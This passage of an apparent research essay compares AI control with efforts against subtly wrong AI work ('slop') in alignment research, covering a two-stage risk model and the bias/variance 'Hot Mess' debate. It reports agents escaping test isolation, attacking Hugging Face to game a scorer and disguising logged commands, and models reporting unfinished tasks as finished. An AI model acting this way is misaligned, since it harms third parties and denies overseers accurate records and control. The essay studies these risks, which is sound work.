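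In the disaster Wentworth considers most typical, a company's safety team asks its AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The team can't test it on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, so it accepts the work, and the company builds the stronger system. Bowkis and colleagues later examined this kind of undetected error. Wentworth illustrated slop with AI-made pictures of baby peacocks, which showed tiny birds with fanned-out tails. Real chicks look nothing like that, but people who have never seen one have no obvious reason to doubt the pictures.

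Slop can get past a careful team in several ways. A flattering AI may find clever arguments for the team's favourite ideas. An AI that has to criticise its own proposal may give a reassuring argument with a hidden gap. The team may also correctly conclude that the AI isn't scheming and then trust its work too much.

A reader asked whether people would first test such an AI on problems with checkable answers. Wentworth replied that the same system could make real breakthroughs on those problems and still produce slop about alignment, because training on hard-to-check work rewards answers that suit the evaluators' biases. Later developments fit this fairly well. AI systems have produced hundreds of new mathematical results, while Epoch AI's staff found leading models recycling old ideas in research tasks.

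Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety organisation Redwood Research and is one of the main advocates of AI control, called Wentworth's account of the programme's limits reasonable. But he found it a very unconvincing argument for giving control less than about 20% of all safety research. An early AI that escaped or sabotaged research on a large scale would make almost any later plan harder, so Shlegeris considers preventing this a robust way to reduce risk. He added that slop would probably be much harder to deal with if the AI were also scheming. He gave no detailed calculation for the 20%.

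About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their main disagreement but never debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. They disagree less about how to divide effort than the tone of their exchange suggests, since a programme that takes 20% of the research leaves 80% for everything else.

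Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has since described a danger much like Wentworth's. In April 2026 his *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gave the name "Slopolis" to a future in which highly capable AI systems do poor work and make it look good. Greenblatt thinks this is likely around the time AI fully automates AI research, though he is more hopeful than Wentworth that some employees will notice. He drew much of this from using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which often skipped the harder parts of a large task and reported that they had finished. Those models are now old, and Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that such behaviour would become much rarer within a year. He thought it very likely to persist on work that even experts struggle to check.

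### A model with two stages

Another reader of the exchange put numbers on it. Humanity first has to survive early advanced AI, where the danger is scheming, and then superintelligence, where the danger is that people have relied on bad research. If q₁ and q₂ are the risks at the two stages, then

P(survival) = (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂)

With a risk of 10% at the first stage and 99% at the second, the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. Suppose that a billion dollars halves the odds of failure at whichever stage receives it. At the first stage, the odds fall from 1:9 to 1:18, reducing the risk to about 5.3%. At the second, they fall from 99:1 to 49.5:1, reducing the risk to about 98%. The money does far more good at the second stage, even though failure there remains very likely. If the risks were 40% and 20%, it would do more good at the first.

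| Risks at the two stages | Survival with no extra money | With a billion for the first stage | With a billion for the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 40% and 20% | 48% | 60% | 53% |

Halving the odds of failure at a stage with risk q multiplies the chance of survival by 1/(1 − q/2), which grows with q. Each new billion should therefore go to the stage with the larger remaining risk. In the first example, the second stage would receive the first ten billion before its risk fell below 10%. In the second example, the first two billion would go to the first stage and the third billion to the second stage.

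The reader who proposed the model concluded that people should spend billions on both. Even the smaller gain in the first example, about 0.05 percentage points, amounts to nearly four million expected lives in a population of eight billion. This is a good argument for a larger total budget, but it doesn't help a team decide how to divide its effort when it already has the money and only ten suitable researchers.

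The model assumes that a billion dollars buys the same improvement at either stage. In a discussion of his essay, Greenblatt guessed that about a third of the risk comes from systems that scheme before AI makes human researchers obsolete, and two thirds from later on. He still favoured putting about 1.5 times as much effort into the risk from early schemers as into a safe handover of research to AI, because work on the handover is harder to do without also speeding up AI in general. Another researcher replied that there are plenty of things to try on the handover, and that more safety researchers should probably work on it.

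The model also treats the stages as separate, with one danger in each. But a scheming AI at the first stage could corrupt the research that the second depends on, so catching it would reduce both risks. A superintelligence can also scheme, and Greenblatt expects to worry much more about scheming once AI is well past the point of automating AI research.

Some critics of AI control doubt that extra safety work always helps. Methods for getting useful research out of AI can speed up work on stronger AI as much as work on safety, leaving people no better prepared. Shlegeris answered that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options. Another critic feared that preventing small disasters would remove the warnings that might make people act. But catching an AI trying to cause a disaster would also warn people, and would do less harm.

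Finally, the model counts only survival. It leaves out losses such as a ministry losing its wild bees or a navy boarding the wrong ship. These losses are the more immediate concern for organisations that use today's advisors, and errors at any stage can cause them.

### Consistent and erratic errors

Wentworth's argument assumes that AI systems will be wrong in a way that keeps looking right. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent and how much is erratic, using the formula

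error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have high bias, because it would fail in the same way every time.

Hägele and colleagues usually gave each model the same question at least 30 times. They used tests of science and general knowledge, programming tasks, and questions such as whether the model would accept being switched off. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI models and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all now well behind the best models.

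The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Even among attempts at the same question, the longer half was more erratic than the shorter half, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as erratic or slightly more so. Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI may fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

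Critics objected to this conclusion more than to the measurements. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) pointed out that the share of variance does not measure how often or how badly a model fails. A model that is almost always right can count as highly incoherent if its few errors are scattered, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thought the results on model size leaned against the conclusion and could not be extended to superintelligence.

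*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* explains the effect of length differently. A long argument can make more answers seem plausible than a short one can, so the scatter may come from the questions rather than the models. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that erratic errors have several causes, each with its own remedy.

Sohl-Dickstein, the senior author, admitted that parts of the blog post announcing the work were sloppy and revised it. He defended the link between length and erratic error as extremely robust, and argued that measured trends predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do. He also pointed out that the framework can represent a deceptive schemer, which would show up as bias.

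The critics are right that the experiments can't show how likely a takeover is. The distinction is still useful to anyone who consults an advisor, because repetition removes erratic errors and leaves consistent ones alone. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with one of the OpenAI models. Averaging E answers to a question divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged, so the typical error of the average is

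√(bias² + variance/E)

Suppose a ministry plans to test its fungus on an island 35 km from the mainland and asks how far the spores can travel. The true answer is 40 km. An erratic advisor's answers average 40 km but typically miss by 10 km. A consistent advisor's answers average 30 km and vary by 1 km.

| Answers averaged | Typical error, erratic advisor | Typical error, consistent advisor |
|---|---|---|
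| 1 | 10 km | 10 km |
| 4 | 5 km | 10 km |
| 25 | 2 km | 10 km |
| 100 | 1 km | 10 km |

After 25 answers, the ministry with the erratic advisor will almost certainly choose another island. The ministry with the consistent advisor will go ahead, and the spores will reach the mainland. The variation in the erratic advisor's answers would also have alerted the first ministry that something was wrong, while the second ministry saw answers that nearly agreed. A panel of advisors with a shared blind spot has the same weakness as the consistent advisor.

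Erratic errors are a bigger problem for an agent that acts on its own than for an advisor, because the agent usually can't undo an action and try again, while an advisor's user can repeat the question before anyone acts. As advisors' erratic errors become easier to remove, a growing share of the effort should go to their consistent errors.

*The Hot Mess of AI* presents evidence that AI models fail erratically, but its main tests had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had not rewarded the wrong thing on them. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that the resulting bias will dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink. Advice that people can judge only by how convincing it sounds is a good example, so the paper gives reason to expect many systematic errors in AI advice on alignment research.

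### The July break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI tested AI agents' ability to break into software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on an unauthorised board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds.

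Measures against error would have been nearly useless in this case, because no one acted on a wrong answer. A calibrated forecast or a second opinion would not have kept the agents out of Hugging Face's servers, though stronger isolation might have. The episode is almost the reverse of the one with the Chinese ship, and it is strong evidence against postponing limits on AI power.

The incident also shows that unsanctioned behaviour can be coherent. Hundreds of agents pursued a shared aim for days, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra expected that within another six months leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation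 running inside an AI company. These are one person's judgements, but Cotra had spent days examining the agents' records.

However, the agents were aiming for a passing score, and the deception the investigators saw was directed at the automatic scorer. Cotra says the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. The incident therefore makes early scheming more plausible, but it doesn't show that any of these agents had a lasting hidden objective. It should raise most people's estimate of the first-stage risk, and it counts against Wentworth's expectation that the problem will be rare or easily fixed. It gives no reason to lower the estimate of the second-stage risk.

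Human misjudgement also contributed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Limits on power depend on people noticing when they fail and responding.

### What to pay for

Money for preventing error can go to calibration, verification, independent advice or support for human judgement. Society's need for more of each depends partly on what customers already buy. The table gives a rough assessment.

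| Work | What it would prevent | Who could pay for more | What commercial demand already supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | People acting on a wrong answer because it sounded certain | Insurers and governments, which bear much of the cost of disasters | Fewer invented facts and good forecasts of ordinary events, but few tested estimates of rare catastrophes |
| Verification | People checking a wrong answer and accepting it | AI developers, if regulators require it, and public research funders | Tests for code and tools for proofs, but little for answers that take decades to check or have no agreed method |
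| Independent advice | Many users making the same mistake at once | Governments and foundations, because the benefit is spread over everyone | Several competing models, but with similar training and overlapping errors |
| Support for human judgement | People following advice that they had good reason to reject | The organisations that make the decisions, and professional bodies | Courses in using AI, but little practice in working without it |

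Customers pay for protection against losses that they would bear themselves. In an earlier example, a check that caught 70% of errors was worth up to 14, because wrong advice had a 2% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Suppose a company would bear only 50 of that loss before it went bankrupt, and the rest would fall on other people. The check is then worth only

0.02 × 0.70 × 50 = 0.7

to the company. If it costs 2, the company won't buy it, although society would gain seven times what it cost. A regulator could require the check, or require insurance against the full loss so that the insurer has a reason to insist on it.

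Companies want AI that performs well on difficult work, and this demand will solve part of the problem. Redwood Research expects the more noticeable forms of overselling to decline quickly for this reason. But developers could build stronger AI by concentrating on tasks with measurable results, and safety research might then benefit very little. Carlsmith expects commercial pressure to help, but he also warns that alignment research may be harder to evaluate than the other work companies want to automate.

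Public and charitable money is therefore best spent on verifying work that is hard to check. The other efforts also depend on this, because without a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, nobody can score an advisor's confidence, measure how often two advisors err together, or find out whether reviewers reject bad advice. Research problems with known but unpublished answers would help with all of these, as would long field trials.

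Human judgement is probably the next priority, and organisations can support it without waiting for a research breakthrough. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that alignment research is mainly short of people who can turn a vague worry into a precise question and decide which questions matter. As AI makes experiments cheap to run, one such person can direct much more work. The paper therefore calls for funders to stop paying for extra capacity to run experiments. Customers have little reason to train these people, since the training takes years and those who finish it can leave for another employer.

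People disagree about whether outside funders should make AI's work more reliable at all. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* accepts Wentworth's account as plausible and suggests that it brings the interests of safety researchers and AI developers closer together, since both want less slop. A critic replied that better AI researchers would speed up dangerous work just as much, and that people can't spare the time. Greenblatt's suggestion avoids some of these problems. Safety researchers would concentrate on conceptual work that is very hard to check, which developers have less reason to improve, and would press the companies to fix the rest themselves.

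### Work that serves both aims

Some of the best work reduces both dangers. The clearest example is to stop training AI systems to look successful. Redwood Research attributes much of the overselling in current models to poor grading of hard-to-check tasks, which rewards work that looks good. An advisor with this tendency hides the gaps in its report, and an agent with it may break into a server to get a better score. Greenblatt thinks stronger forms of this tendency could lead to a takeover. Better grading would therefore make advice more accurate and agents less dangerous.

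Better oversight would also help both to limit AI power and to prevent AI error. As *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out, people can't reliably correct a system whose faults are too subtle for them to catch. This is true whether the faults are deliberate or accidental. A method that revealed false steps in a long safety argument would be valuable even if nobody could tell whether the errors were deliberate.

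Reviewers also need records they can trust. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents disguised some of their actions, so the record showed one command while the computer ran another. These were small tests, but the false records could have misled a reviewer looking for an honest mistake as easily as one looking for an attack. Developers should therefore keep the records where the AI can't alter them. Checking the AI's work accurately depends on this limit on its power.

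A company can use the same records to decide where to put its next hour of effort. It could plant honest mistakes and sabotage in a batch of AI research and measure what share of each its reviewers catch. If they catch 60% of the sabotage but only 20% of the mistakes, the company should probably put more effort into finding mistakes, unless it has reason to think sabotage is much more common or would do much more harm.
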